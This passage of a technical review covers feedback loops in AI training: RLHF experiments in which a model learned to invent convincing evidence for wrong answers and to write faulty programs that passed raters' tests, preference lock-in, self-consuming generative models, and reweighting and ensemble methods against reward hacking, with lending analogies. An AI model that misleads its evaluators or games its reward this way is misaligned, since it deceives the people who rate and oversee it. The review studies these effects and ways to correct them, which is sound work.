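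In one task, the model answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens. Each question had one right and one wrong answer, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. The researchers trained it with either a task-specific reward model or a general one. The task-specific model was fitted to people's judgments of such arguments, and the general one was fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots' answers. In the other task, the model wrote programs, and its reward depended on passing the two easiest tests for each problem. The researchers chose this reward because their raters also relied on a few simple tests.

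Thirty-five raters had three minutes for each reading question, with the passage in front of them. Ten students had ten minutes for each program. They earned more for correct judgments and didn't know which version of the model had produced an output. RLHF barely improved the models' correctness, but it changed the raters' judgments:

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
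|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Raters' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that raters approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last row covers only questions that both versions got wrong. Random guessing would misjudge half of the reading answers, so people did worse than chance with the task-specific reward.

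The trained model invented more convincing evidence for its wrong answers, and some of its faulty programs passed every test that the students wrote. The raters had not become careless. Those judging the reading model used the full three minutes for both versions, and the students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds on average, compared with 540).

The model's outputs changed in ways that made the raters' existing weaknesses matter more, but nothing in this experiment suggests that the raters' standards changed. The result is therefore closer to overoptimization than to a lasting effect on people. It would still damage the next round of training, because 65 of every 100 wrong answers would be labeled correct in the new data, up from 41, and collecting more labels of the same kind would not average out these errors.

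Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll set out to build on the experiment but found serious faults in it, described in their ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. During training, the code cut off each passage after 482 tokens, and GPT-4o judged that in 86–88% of cases the remaining text was not enough to determine the answer. The reward model never received the passage, so it had no basis for scoring correctness. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and persuasive argument was the main way left to raise its score.

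The three repeated the training with the general reward, but gave both models the full passage. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they shortened the passages again and withheld them from the reward model, but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the passage explains most of the improvement.

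Chandna and his co-authors did not repeat the human study, so the finding that people approved more of the original model's wrong answers still stands. They also didn't rerun the task-specific or programming experiments, although they found that the code had cut off about a third of the programming problems. Wen and his co-authors replied that limited information is a realistic part of human evaluation. That is a fair reason to use a reward model that can't check everything, but a developer would normally fix a policy that isn't given the document it has to answer questions about. The experiment is good evidence that training can reward persuasion when the model can't work out the right answer, but it doesn't show how large the effect is in ordinary RLHF. Chandna and his co-authors don't dispute the general risk, and they note that training on users' feedback has already misled people in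 real products.

### Labels that shift without a change of mind

A changed label doesn't prove that a rater's preference has changed, because labels can be unstable even when nothing has happened to the rater. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested this by secretly swapping participants' choices, so that they appeared to have preferred the text they had rejected. Participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps, which suggests that many of them had no firm preference or had already forgotten it.

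*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbots, identical content received ratings across the entire scale. It recommends checking whether raters give the same answer when shown the same item again. Without such repeats, a developer who compares this year's labels with last year's can't tell how much of the difference is noise.

Raters' expectations can also change their labels. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, 2025) reports a human study in which people's preferences depended on what they believed the AI system being trained could do, and simple interventions changed those beliefs. As language models improve, raters may therefore expect more and mark down answers they once accepted, even though what they want from a model hasn't changed.

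### What writing assistants do to opinions and style

Some experiments suggest that models can affect more than a momentary judgment. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites three on AI help with writing and other creative work. Jakesch and colleagues (2023) found that people who wrote with an assistant biased toward one side of an issue shifted their own opinions on it afterward. Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that AI help made people's creative work more alike. Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) found that help from a language model systematically changed the tone, vocabulary and meaning of people's writing.

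Only the first of these measured what people thought. A writer may accept a suggestion to save time and still prefer their own style, so more uniform writing doesn't show that people's tastes have become more uniform. The writing can still affect future models, which may learn from it.

These experiments also cover only models' influence on people. To complete a feedback loop, the next model would have to learn from the people whose views had changed.

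### The lock-in hypothesis

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that such a loop can leave a whole population stuck with a false belief. In their mathematical model, one AI system and N − 1 people estimate the same unknown number, and each person keeps taking noisy measurements of it. In every round, the AI combines everyone's current estimates, and each person combines the AI's answer with their own measurements. People treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it already includes their own estimates. They therefore count their own evidence twice and become overconfident, and the AI then learns from their overconfident estimates.

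The strength of the loop depends on two numbers. λ₁ is the weight the AI gives to each person's estimate, and λ₂ is the weight each person gives to the AI's, where 1 means that they trust the other's estimate as much as their own. When evidence passes from the people to the AI and back, its weight is multiplied by

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂.

If this product is at most 1, everyone eventually reaches the right answer. If it is above 1, the probability that they do is zero. With 100 people and both weights at 0.09, the product is 0.81, and after ten trips around the loop old evidence has only 12% of its original weight. With both weights at 0.11, the product is 1.21, and after ten trips old evidence has almost seven times its original weight. Early measurement errors then grow faster than new measurements can correct them, and the group becomes certain of a wrong number.

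Even a chatbot with millions of users might not exceed this limit. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give less weight to each opinion as the group gets larger, which would lower the product. The mathematical model also leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI learns from sources other than its users.

The researchers next simulated the loop with a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, playing both 100 artificial people and an authority they consulted about four controversial claims from Reddit. On every topic, the artificial people's views ended up close together near one extreme. But the researchers had told them to consult the authority and had set how much they should trust it, so the simulation is weak evidence of how real people would respond.

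The real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had over a year on a site offering access to ChatGPT's models. Qiu and his co-authors extracted the concepts in users' messages and arranged them in a tree, from general to specific. They measured diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts were in it. Their main measure used only the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

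Over the year, this diversity fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. As a second test, the researchers checked whether the trend bent suddenly on the days when the site switched to a newer version of a model. Most other influences change gradually, so they shouldn't cause a bend on exactly those days. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three switches. The researchers also studied the most active 1% of users, allowing for differences between individuals. The results on all six measures suggested that switches reduced diversity, but only two were statistically significant, and the result on the main measure was not (p = 0.07).

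Even if the switches did reduce diversity, the cause might not be a feedback loop. A new version may change what people write about because it is better at certain tasks, without having learned anything from its users. People may also raise fewer subjects with a chatbot while their opinions stay just as varied. The data show which prompts people wrote, but not how they would have judged the same response before and after a switch. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and aren't certain why the drops occurred. They propose randomized experiments, for example with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers.

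### Retraining on the outputs users select

A model's outputs can become more alike even if nobody's preferences change. Users of the image generator Midjourney, for example, see four images for each prompt and can request a larger version of the one they like. The public dataset JourneyDB contains images that users selected this way. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens when developers repeatedly retrain a model on such selections.

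In each round, the model generates K outputs and a user picks one. The chance of picking an output with score r is proportional to e^r, which extends the Bradley-Terry formula from two options to K. The next model is trained to reproduce the selected outputs, without any scores or rejected outputs.

Suppose that a model produces two types of output, A and B, half the time each. Users see two outputs at a time. A's score is one point higher, so they choose it in 73.1% of mixed pairs. If A's share of the outputs is p, both outputs in a pair are A with probability p², and the pair is mixed with probability 2p(1 − p). A's share of the selected outputs is therefore

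p² + 2p(1 − p) × 0.731.

The middle column of this table shows A's share if the model retrains only on selected outputs. The right-hand column shows A's share if half of each training set is reference data, which contains equal amounts of A and B and which the model neither produced nor selected.

| Round | Selected outputs only | Half reference data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 62% | 56% |
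| 2 | 72% | 59% |
| 3 | 82% | 60% |
| 4 | 89% | 60% |
| 5 | 93% | 61% |
| Long run | 100% | 61% |

Without reference data, B almost disappears within a few rounds. Users still choose B in 27% of mixed pairs, but by round five only about one pair in eight is mixed. Someone who looked only at the outputs might wrongly conclude that people had stopped liking B.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that this happens generally. The average of e^r rises in every round as long as the outputs' scores differ, and the model ends up producing only the highest-scoring of the outputs it could produce at the start. If users choose among very many outputs, t rounds of selection have the same result as the exact RLHF solution with β = 1/t, so each further round has the same effect as weakening the KL penalty.

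With reference data in the training set, A becomes more common, as users prefer, but B doesn't disappear. The researchers also prove that if users choose between two outputs and their selections make up a third of the training data, the model's KL divergence from the reference data never exceeds 0.69 nats. In the example with A and B, the divergence would be only about 0.007 nats, far below this limit.

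They tested this with an image generator trained on ten classes of pictures, such as airplanes and frogs. A classifier took the place of users and favored images it could recognize with confidence. The rule was not written to favor any class, but the classes became more and more unequal because the classifier was more confident about some than others. When two-thirds of the training data were real images, the classes stayed roughly equal and the average score still rose.

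Reference data may not be enough if some of the selections are deliberately misleading. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found in a similar experiment that adding a limited amount of real data failed to protect a model from such selections.

### When preferences follow the outputs

Wei and colleagues extend this theory to users whose preferences change. They describe each output by a list of features and a user's taste by a list of the same length. An output's score depends on how well its features match the user's taste. Two rules then apply in every round:

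- next outputs = (1 − s) × reference data + s × selected outputs
- next taste = (1 − b) × current taste + b × average features of the next outputs

Here, s is the share of the training data that users selected, and b is the speed at which their taste moves toward what they see.

To see what the second rule adds, suppose users like A and B equally, but the model produces A 60% of the time. Without reference data or any change in taste, A's share would stay at 60%, because users would pick A and B equally often from mixed pairs. Now suppose taste moves a tenth of the way toward the outputs each round. Seeing more of A makes users like it a little better and select it more often, so the next model produces more of it. If small differences in taste affect users' choices as strongly as they do in the researchers' main experiments, A's share is 72% after five rounds and 99% after ten. Users who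 were once indifferent would now choose A in 89% of mixed pairs. If the model had started with 60% B, they would have come to prefer B just as strongly.

The researchers prove that without reference data, every possible output has an end state in which the model produces only that output and users' taste matches it exactly. These end states are stable in the sense used in performative prediction, because retraining changes nothing. If one output starts with a large enough advantage, the system reaches that output's end state.

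They also prove that with enough reference data, the system reaches the same end state from any starting point. In the example with A and B, this requires an evenly split reference set to make up more than about 56% of the training data. If it makes up 80%, A's share returns to 50% and users become indifferent again. If it makes up half, the system can still end at either 64% A or 64% B, although that amount was enough for a single outcome when preferences were fixed.

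The general proof covers the worst case and requires far more reference data than this example does. At the settings of the main experiments, it would allow at most about one selected output per ten billion training examples.

In practice, much less reference data was enough. Wei and colleagues trained a small image generator on the same ten classes and used a formula in place of users to choose images. When the formula initially favored airplanes and there was no reference data, their share rose from about 10% to more than 95% in 20 rounds. When it initially favored cats, the outputs moved toward cats. With 90% real images, all the classes stayed close to equal in both cases. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, behaved similarly with news texts. When the formula favored sports and there was no reference data, the share of sports stories passed 90% by the tenth round.

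These experiments test selection well but changing preferences poorly, because taste moved only 1% of the way toward the outputs in each round, or about 18% over 20 rounds. The researchers attribute the collapse to the lack of reference data, not changes in taste. When they raised the rate of taste change to 30% per round, airplanes took over more slowly, because the initially balanced images weakened the preference for airplanes.

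No people took part, and the theory assumes that people come to like what they see more of. Real users may instead get bored with it and start choosing the rarer type, in which case the loop would tend to correct itself.

Wei and colleagues also give a method for choosing the cheapest reference data that keeps certain kinds of output from disappearing. In one test, four of the ten classes each had to make up at least 8% of the outputs. Reference data drawn almost entirely from those classes met this requirement with 33% real images, at an assumed cost of 44,043. An even mix of all ten classes fell short with 50% real images but met it with 80%, at an assumed cost of 65,600. In a test with GPT-2, the method brought world news to only 14% of the outputs, short of the required 15%.

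### What a correction should aim for

In this theory, reference data prevents collapse, but if every starting point leads to the same end state, people's original tastes have no effect on the outcome. Even if users had clearly preferred A at first, enough evenly split reference data would eventually make them indifferent. Whoever chooses the reference data therefore also chooses what people end up liking. The researchers acknowledge that someone could use their method to filter out specific content.

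Model outputs can also change people's preferences for the better. Someone who reads a model's good explanations of statistics may learn to spot a bad argument they would once have approved, and their new label for the same response is then better than the old one. Correcting the reward model to match people's first judgments would throw away what they had learned, while always trusting their latest judgments would mean accepting whatever models had persuaded them of.

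For questions with a definite answer, a correction should bring raters' judgments closer to the truth, whether or not it changes the raters themselves. Developers can measure this as Wen and colleagues did, by using questions with known answers and comparing raters' approval of the model's outputs with whether those outputs are correct.

There is no such standard for taste. One possible test is whether people still approve of a change in their taste after they learn what caused it and try the alternatives. But this test is hard to apply, because the change may also have affected how they judge the alternatives.

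A more modest aim is to stop rewarding models for changing people's preferences. Qiu and colleagues point out that current alignment methods assume a model can't influence human feedback. If flattery makes users like flattery more, these methods will therefore count their later ratings as evidence that the flattering responses were good. A correction could remove this advantage and still leave people free to change their minds.

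People also can't change their minds again unless they keep seeing alternatives. In the example where taste follows the outputs, A's share reaches 99% after ten rounds, and only about one pair in 40 still gives users a choice between A and B.

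## Corrections that reuse the data already collected

The default rate is 10% in the lender's records but 22% among all 1,000 applicants. If the lender knows how likely it was to accept each applicant, it may be able to work out the 22% without making more loans.

### Inverse-probability weighting

Suppose 500 of the applicants have a long credit history and 500 have a short one. The lender accepts everyone with a long history, and 20 of them default. It accepts 100 of the others at random, and 40 of them default. In total, 60 of the 600 borrowers default.

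*Inverse-probability weighting* counts each borrower 1/p times, where p is the chance that the lender would accept someone like them. Applicants with a short history had a 20% chance of getting a loan, so each one who got a loan counts as five applicants. Borrowers with a long history count once. This gives 20 + 5 × 40 = 220 defaults among 500 + 5 × 100 = 1,000 applicants, which is the true rate of 22%. To train a model with these weights, the lender multiplies each borrower's training loss by 1/p.

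The estimate becomes unstable when p is small. If the lender had accepted only five applicants with a short history, each would count 100 times. One extra default among them would raise the estimated rate for the whole population by ten percentage points.

### Doubly robust estimation

A lender may not know p exactly, especially if loan officers made the decisions. *Doubly robust estimation* adds a model m(x), which predicts the outcome from the recorded features. The estimate for each applicant is

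m(x) + (D / p(x)) × (Y − m(x)),

where D is 1 if the lender granted the loan and 0 if it didn't, and Y is 1 for a default. For a rejected applicant, this is just the model's prediction. For a borrower, it adds the prediction's error, scaled up to represent similar people who were turned down.

Suppose the model correctly predicts a 4% default rate for applicants with a long history but predicts 30% for those with a short history, whose true rate is 40%. Its average prediction is 17%. Of the 100 borrowers with a short history, 40 defaulted instead of the predicted 30. Counting each of the ten extra defaults five times adds 50 defaults per 1,000 applicants, which raises the estimate to 22%.

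The method also works if the model is right and the probabilities are wrong. Suppose the lender believes it accepted 40% of applicants with a short history, when it really accepted 20%. Weighting alone would then give 20 + 2.5 × 40 = 120 defaults, or 12%. But if the model predicts 40% for this group, its errors average zero even after they are multiplied by the wrong weight, which keeps the estimate at 22%. If the lender makes both mistakes, the estimate is 19.5%.

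### Fixed cutoffs and unobservables

Both methods depend on overlap. If the lender rejects everyone with a short history, p is zero for them and 1/p is undefined. No borrowers with a short history are in the data, so weighting can only make it represent applicants with a long history. The doubly robust estimate can still be computed, but no outcomes correct the model's predictions for the rejected group, so its accuracy depends on how well the model extrapolates from people with a long history.

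*From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) points out that medical decisions can follow similarly sharp rules, because a patient either has the symptoms that justify a test or doesn't. Even if a few patients without the symptoms get tested, the estimates can be very uncertain.

Unobservables are harder to notice because the calculation still gives an answer. In the earlier interview example, the applicants had identical files, but 10% of those who made a good impression would default, compared with 40% of the rest. Suppose there are 1,000 such applicants, half of whom make a good impression, and the loan officer accepts 90% of that half and 10% of the other. The lender then sees 65 defaults among 500 borrowers, a rate of 13%, although 25% of all 1,000 applicants would default.

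According to the files, everyone had a 50% chance of getting a loan, so weighting counts every borrower twice and gives 13% again. Doubly robust estimation doesn't help either, because a model trained on these borrowers also predicts 13%. If the officer had recorded the impressions, the lender could weight the 45 defaults in one group by 1/0.9 and the 20 in the other by 10, which gives the correct total of 250.

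### Reweighting old preference labels

RLHF seems better suited to weighting, because the developer can calculate how likely the policy was to produce each response. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses these probabilities to retrain the reward model as the policy changes, without new labels. "Off-policy" means that the data came from a policy other than the current one.

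The method is meant for a reward model that is *misspecified*, or too simple to represent raters' preferences exactly. Such a model fits best on the kinds of response that are common in its data. Suppose raters like medium-length answers best, choosing them 73% of the time over short ones and 73% of the time over long ones, but the reward model can only add or subtract a fixed number of points for each step in length.

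If 90% of the comparisons are between short and medium answers and 10% are between medium and long ones, the longer answer wins 68% of the time overall. The best fit adds about 0.78 points for each step up in length. Policy training then makes answers longer than raters like. Another million comparisons in the same proportions would give the same 0.78, so the error doesn't come from a lack of data.

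Now suppose the new policy reverses the proportions, so that 90% of the pairs it produces are between medium and long answers. The developer can imitate this by weighting each old comparison of that kind by nine and each of the others by one-ninth. The best fit is then −0.78 points per step, which correctly discourages long answers. A reward model that could score the three lengths separately wouldn't need the weights, because enough data in either proportion would give it the right scores.

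For a prompt x with a chosen response y₁ and a rejected response y₂, the weight is

w = [π_new(y₁ | x) × π_new(y₂ | x)] / [π_old(y₁ | x) × π_old(y₂ | x)].

The probability that the rater prefers y₁ would appear in both the top and bottom of this fraction, so it cancels. This assumes that raters would judge the pair the same way whichever policy produced it. Weighting therefore corrects for a change in the policy's outputs but not for a change in the raters.

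The paper first tests the method on a toy problem where the policy picks points on a plane and the reward model is a tiny neural network. Under standard training, the true reward rose at first and then fell. When the researchers reweighted the data after every 200,000 samples, the policy came close to the best possible result in three rounds. This experiment used the weights exactly as the formula gives them.

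### Why the full weights are impractical for text

A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small changes compound. If the new policy makes each token in a 200-token response 5% more likely, the whole response becomes about 17,000 times as likely (1.05²⁰⁰). If both responses in a pair change this much, the pair's weight is about 300 million.

The answers padded with invented quotations made up one in a million of the old policy's responses and half of the new policy's. If exactly one of 100,000 old comparisons contains such an answer, that comparison gets a weight of about 250,000 and each of the others gets 0.25. A single rater's choice then has 91% of the total weight. More likely, the data contain no padded answers, so there are no comparisons of this kind to reweight.

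The researchers prove an upper limit on the reweighted model's error. The limit is proportional to the largest possible weight, and the part of it that comes from chance variation in the sample falls only with the square root of the number of comparisons. If the largest weight becomes 100 times as large, the developer needs 10,000 times as many comparisons to keep that part the same.

For language models, the researchers therefore flatten the weights by raising them to the power 0.001. A pair that has become 300 million times as likely then has a weight of 1.02. They also divide by a mixture of the old and new probabilities, which caps the ratio at 10 before they apply the power. With both adjustments, no pair can have a weight above 1.0023. A pair loses a tenth of its weight only if it becomes about e¹⁰⁵ times less likely.

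They compare the power of 0.001 to averaging the change in probability over a response's tokens. But for the 106-token responses in their chat experiments, averaging would correspond to a power of about 0.009, so their weights are considerably flatter than averaging would make them.

### Results with nearly equal weights

The researchers used a gold reward model with 8 billion parameters to label about 278,000 pairs of responses. The table shows how often the gold model scored the trained policy's response higher than the dataset's reference response. The last two columns show the results when the researchers reweighted the data and retrained the reward model once or twice during policy training.

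| Task and policy | Starting policy | DPO | Standard RLHF | Reweighted once | Reweighted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 43.7% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 76.1% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 64.8% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5% | 70.3% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 12.4% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
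| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3% | 67.6% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The full method beat standard RLHF in every row, though by much less in chat than in summarization. The first row averages three random seeds, and the others come from one seed each. The method also helped when GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and judged the results, raising the win rate from 57.0% to 70.4%. It increased training time modestly, from 549 to 653 minutes.

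It is less clear that the weights caused the improvement, because the method changes other things at the same time. Standard RLHF penalizes the policy for moving away from the starting policy throughout training. The new method penalizes it for moving away from the policy at the last retraining, which lets it travel farther in total. It also resets the part of the training algorithm that estimates how much reward to expect. The researchers tested these changes separately on summaries with Pythia 1B:

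| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | 59.6% |
| Standard RLHF with the reset | 60.0% |
| Standard RLHF with the new KL reference | 67.5% |
| Full method, reweighted once | 68.6% |
| Full method, reweighted twice | 71.7% |

Changing the KL reference alone gave 7.9 of the 12.1 points that the full method gained. The remaining 4.2 points could come from the weights or from training a new reward model, which may have different random errors that the policy hasn't yet learned to exploit. These figures come from a single seed, and the win rates in the three-seed experiment had standard deviations of 2 to 3 points, so some of the gap could also be chance.

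A run that retrained the reward model with equal weights would separate these explanations, but the paper doesn't report one. It compares several powers, again with one seed each. Without the cap, the win rate was 74.3% with a power of 0.001, 70.0% with 0.003, 74.3% with 0.01 and 72.2% with 0.03. If the weights caused the improvement, one might expect stronger weights to have a clearer effect. The results are good evidence for the whole procedure but weak evidence for importance weighting itself, at least with language models.

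### Worst-case bounds

A lender can still work out how wrong its figures could be when some applicants had no chance of a loan. Suppose it accepts 60% of applicants and 80% of them repay. The overall repayment rate would be between 48%, if none of the rejected applicants would have repaid, and 88%, if all of them would have.

These bounds hold whatever the loan officers knew and however they decided. But the range is as wide as the share of applicants the lender rejects, so more applications under the same policy wouldn't narrow it. Only an assumption or outside information can do that. If we assume the rejected applicants are no more likely to repay than the accepted ones, the overall repayment rate is at most 80%. If a credit bureau's records also show that at least half of the rejected applicants would have repaid, the rate is at least 68%.

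### Robust retraining

Valdrighi and colleagues build such bounds into repeated retraining. Their method uses the ordinary loss for accepted applicants, whose outcomes the lender knows. For a rejected applicant, it needs only a lower limit l and an upper limit u on the chance of repayment. Let Δ be the model's loss if the applicant repays minus its loss if they default. The expected loss is then

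loss if they default + (chance of repayment) × Δ.

This is a straight line in the chance of repayment, so it is highest at either l or u. The researchers use a smooth formula that is always slightly higher than this maximum:

worst-case loss = loss if they default + log(e^(lΔ) + e^(uΔ)).

If the lender knows nothing about a kind of applicant, l is 0 and u is 1, and the prediction with the lowest worst-case loss is 50%. If the lender knows that the chance of repayment is between 10% and 30%, the best prediction is about 21%. The method stops a model from making confident predictions about people whose outcomes are missing from its training data.

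In the one-feature example where accept-only retraining pushed the model to the limit of 5, one round of robust retraining would produce a value of about 0.1, close to the correct value of 0. But the model would still wrongly reject 90% of applicants, because it would give them a 47% chance of repayment, just under the cutoff.

The researchers' guarantee concerns this kind of closeness. For any deployed model, they compare the result of one round of robust retraining with the result of retraining on everyone's outcomes. For logistic regression, the distance between the two is at most

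κ = (R / γ) × average of (u − l), counting accepted applicants as zero,

where R is the largest possible size of an applicant's list of features and γ is the curvature of the loss from the theorem on repeated retraining. If the conditions of that theorem hold, the model's distance from the stable model is eventually at most about κ / (1 − εβ/γ).

Suppose R/γ is 5, the lender rejects 40% of applicants, and the limits for each rejected applicant are 0.1 apart. Then κ is 5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.2. If εβ/γ is 0.5, full retraining would at least halve the distance to the stable model each round, while the missing labels can add as much as 0.2 to it. These effects balance at a distance of 0.4. With limits of 0 and 1 for every rejected applicant, the guaranteed distance would be ten times as large. The theorem shows only that robust retraining stays within the guaranteed distance, not that it settles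 down.

#### The lending simulation

Valdrighi and colleagues narrow the limits by assuming that similar applicants have similar chances of repayment. Their *smoothness constant* L is the most that the chance can change per unit of distance between two applicants' features. If L is 0.15 and accepted applicants of a certain kind repay 60% of the time, a rejected applicant half a unit away from them must have a chance between 52.5% and 67.5%. Accepted applicants from earlier rounds can narrow the limits further, provided that the model doesn't affect repayment in other ways.

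The researchers tested this in a simulation based on US credit-score data, with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds. The average gap between the limits for rejected applicants fell to 0.08. Robust retraining had nearly the same loss as retraining with everyone's outcomes. Among the methods that didn't have everyone's outcomes, it ended closest to the stable model.

The doubly robust method diverged, with very high losses. The simulated lender used a fixed cutoff, so every applicant's true chance of a loan was either 0 or 1. The researchers used the model's predicted chance of repayment instead, so the prediction error for an accepted applicant with a prediction of 50% was counted twice, even though that applicant had been certain to get a loan. The result is evidence against using doubly robust estimation where its assumptions fail, but not against using it for a lender that accepts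 some applicants at random and records the probabilities of acceptance.

Chang and Wiens's own method, another competitor, did better. It fills in missing labels with the model's predictions and adjusts them using each person's estimated chance of getting a label. It relies on the same kind of product as ImplicitRM, since a recorded diagnosis requires both a disease and a test. When credit scores reacted more strongly to the model, this method matched the loss of retraining with everyone's outcomes, even though it ended farther from the stable model than robust retraining did. Distance from the stable model is therefore an imperfect guide to how well a model predicts.

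#### A constant that accepted cases can't reveal

The main experiments gave robust retraining the correct value of L, 0.15. A real lender with a fixed cutoff can't calculate L from its own records. Repayment might decline gently among the people it accepts and fall sharply just below the cutoff, but its records would look the same without that sharp fall.

Valdrighi and colleagues tested what happens if the lender gets L wrong. The distance from the stable model rose from 0.212 to 0.282 when L was 50% too high and fell to 0.159 when it was 50% too low. The loss barely changed in either case. But a value that is too low can produce limits that exclude the truth, which removes the guarantee, and the good result with the low value may be specific to this simulation.

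An expert could supply a cautious value, or the lender could estimate one by accepting some applicants at random. In the simulation, 2,000 random acceptances gave an estimate of 0.287, almost twice the true value, because the method is designed to err on the high side. Using this estimate instead of the correct value raised the loss by only 0.001. However, accepting applicants at random means collecting new data.

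### Pessimistic reward estimates

In RLHF, a developer can try to limit overoptimization by lowering the scores of responses about which the reward model is uncertain, so that training reinforces them less. This doesn't make the reward model more accurate, and it also discourages good but unfamiliar responses, much as a cautious lender turns down good applicants it knows little about.

To measure uncertainty, developers often train an *ensemble*, a group of reward models that learn from the same or similar labels but differ in details such as their random starting points. Coste and colleagues (2024) compared three ways of combining the scores: taking the average, taking the lowest, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three are special cases or approximations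 of one formula:

pessimistic score = −β × log(average of e^(−r/β) over the reward models).

This is close to the average score when β is large and close to the lowest score when β is near zero. If the scores are normally distributed, it equals the average minus the variance divided by 2β. The researchers set β equal to the strength of the KL penalty for simplicity, though a developer could choose the two separately.

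Suppose that eight of ten reward models give a response a score of 2 and the other two give it −2. The rules then produce these scores:

| Rule | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Lowest score | −2 | −2 |
| Full formula | −0.5 | −1.8 |
| Average minus variance / 2β | −0.2 | −13.0 |

With β = 0.1, the variance penalty gives a score far below any of the ten models' scores, because those scores are far from normally distributed. The variance estimate is also unreliable for small ensembles. With five models, its typical error is about 71% of the true variance. Using the lowest score avoids estimating the variance but ignores the other models' scores. Hahami and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues in which the lowest score did worse than the average when the ensemble was small or its members made similar mistakes.

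Pessimism has worked in some experiments. Coste and colleagues found that pessimistic rules reduced overoptimization. In Wolf and colleagues' study of iterated RLHF, taking the lowest score across rounds did well with the larger reward models. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a single reward model to be pessimistic instead of combining several. A policy trained against this model did better without a KL penalty than with one, whereas a policy trained against the original reward model overoptimized without the penalty.

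Afrin and Shihab (2026) found a much smaller advantage over a plain average in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics questions, and five reward models scored them. Each rule then picked one answer per question, and the researchers checked whether it was correct. For 44 of the questions, at least one of the 32 answers was correct.

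| Rule for picking an answer | Correct answers out of 120 |
|---|---|
| Best single reward model | 9 |
| Average of five | 12 |
| Lowest of five | 13 |
| Average minus uncertainty penalty | 13 |

One extra correct answer could easily be chance. But five reward models together picked a correct answer more often than single models did on average, by 2.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 5.8), which supports using several. The test covered one task and one weak model that rarely answered correctly, and it selected answers from a fixed set. Reinforcement learning can push a policy much further toward the reward models' errors, so pessimism might matter more there than it did in this test.

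The size of an ensemble can also be misleading. If the errors of J reward models are equally large and have an average correlation of ρ, averaging their scores reduces random error as much as

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent models would. With a correlation of 0.5, five models are worth 1.7 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be worth only two. In another of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four reward models were worth about 1.5.

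*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies the lowest-score rule to DPO. It trains several policies and treats the score each one implies as an independent estimate of the true reward. This can protect against random errors in individual policies. But if raters made the same mistake throughout the data, every policy could learn it.

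The same applies to any ensemble. If all five reward models overrate answers with invented quotations by two points, the average and the lowest score are both two points too high, and the models' scores differ no more than usual. Afrin and Shihab prove that such a shared error can't be detected from the scores alone, because the scores would be the same if the answers really were two points better. Detecting it requires evidence from outside the ensemble, such as checking whether the quotations are real.

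## Corrections that collect different data

Reweighting and pessimism can limit the harm from missing labels, but they can't supply the labels. Some labels therefore have to come from cases the current model would reject.

### Accepting some applicants at random

*Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) shows how a lender that decides by a cutoff can get stuck with one that is too strict. Suppose the lender's learning method changes the cutoff only in response to mistakes in the data. If everyone the lender accepts repays, the data contain no mistakes, so the lender never relaxes the cutoff. It therefore never reaches the best policy, even if that policy is also a cutoff.

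Many models don't learn this way. A logistic regression also predicts outcomes for rejected applicants, which could lead the lender to accept more of them, but it has to extrapolate from the people already accepted. The researchers simulated this with real distributions of US credit scores and a bank that needed 70% of borrowers to repay. The bank first lent to everyone above a certain score, then fitted a model to the outcomes. If the first cutoff was 650 or higher, the model's decisions were almost useless, no matter how much data the bank collected. More lenient cutoffs could lead to nearly optimal decisions.

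Kilbertus and colleagues propose giving every kind of applicant some chance of a loan. In one version, the lender accepts everyone whose score is at least zero and accepts anyone below that with probability σ(score). A person one point below the cutoff has a 27% chance of a loan, and a person three points below has a 5% chance. Since the lender knows these probabilities, it can use inverse-probability weighting to learn about the whole population. The researchers prove that policies of this kind can get as close as the lender likes to the best possible result.

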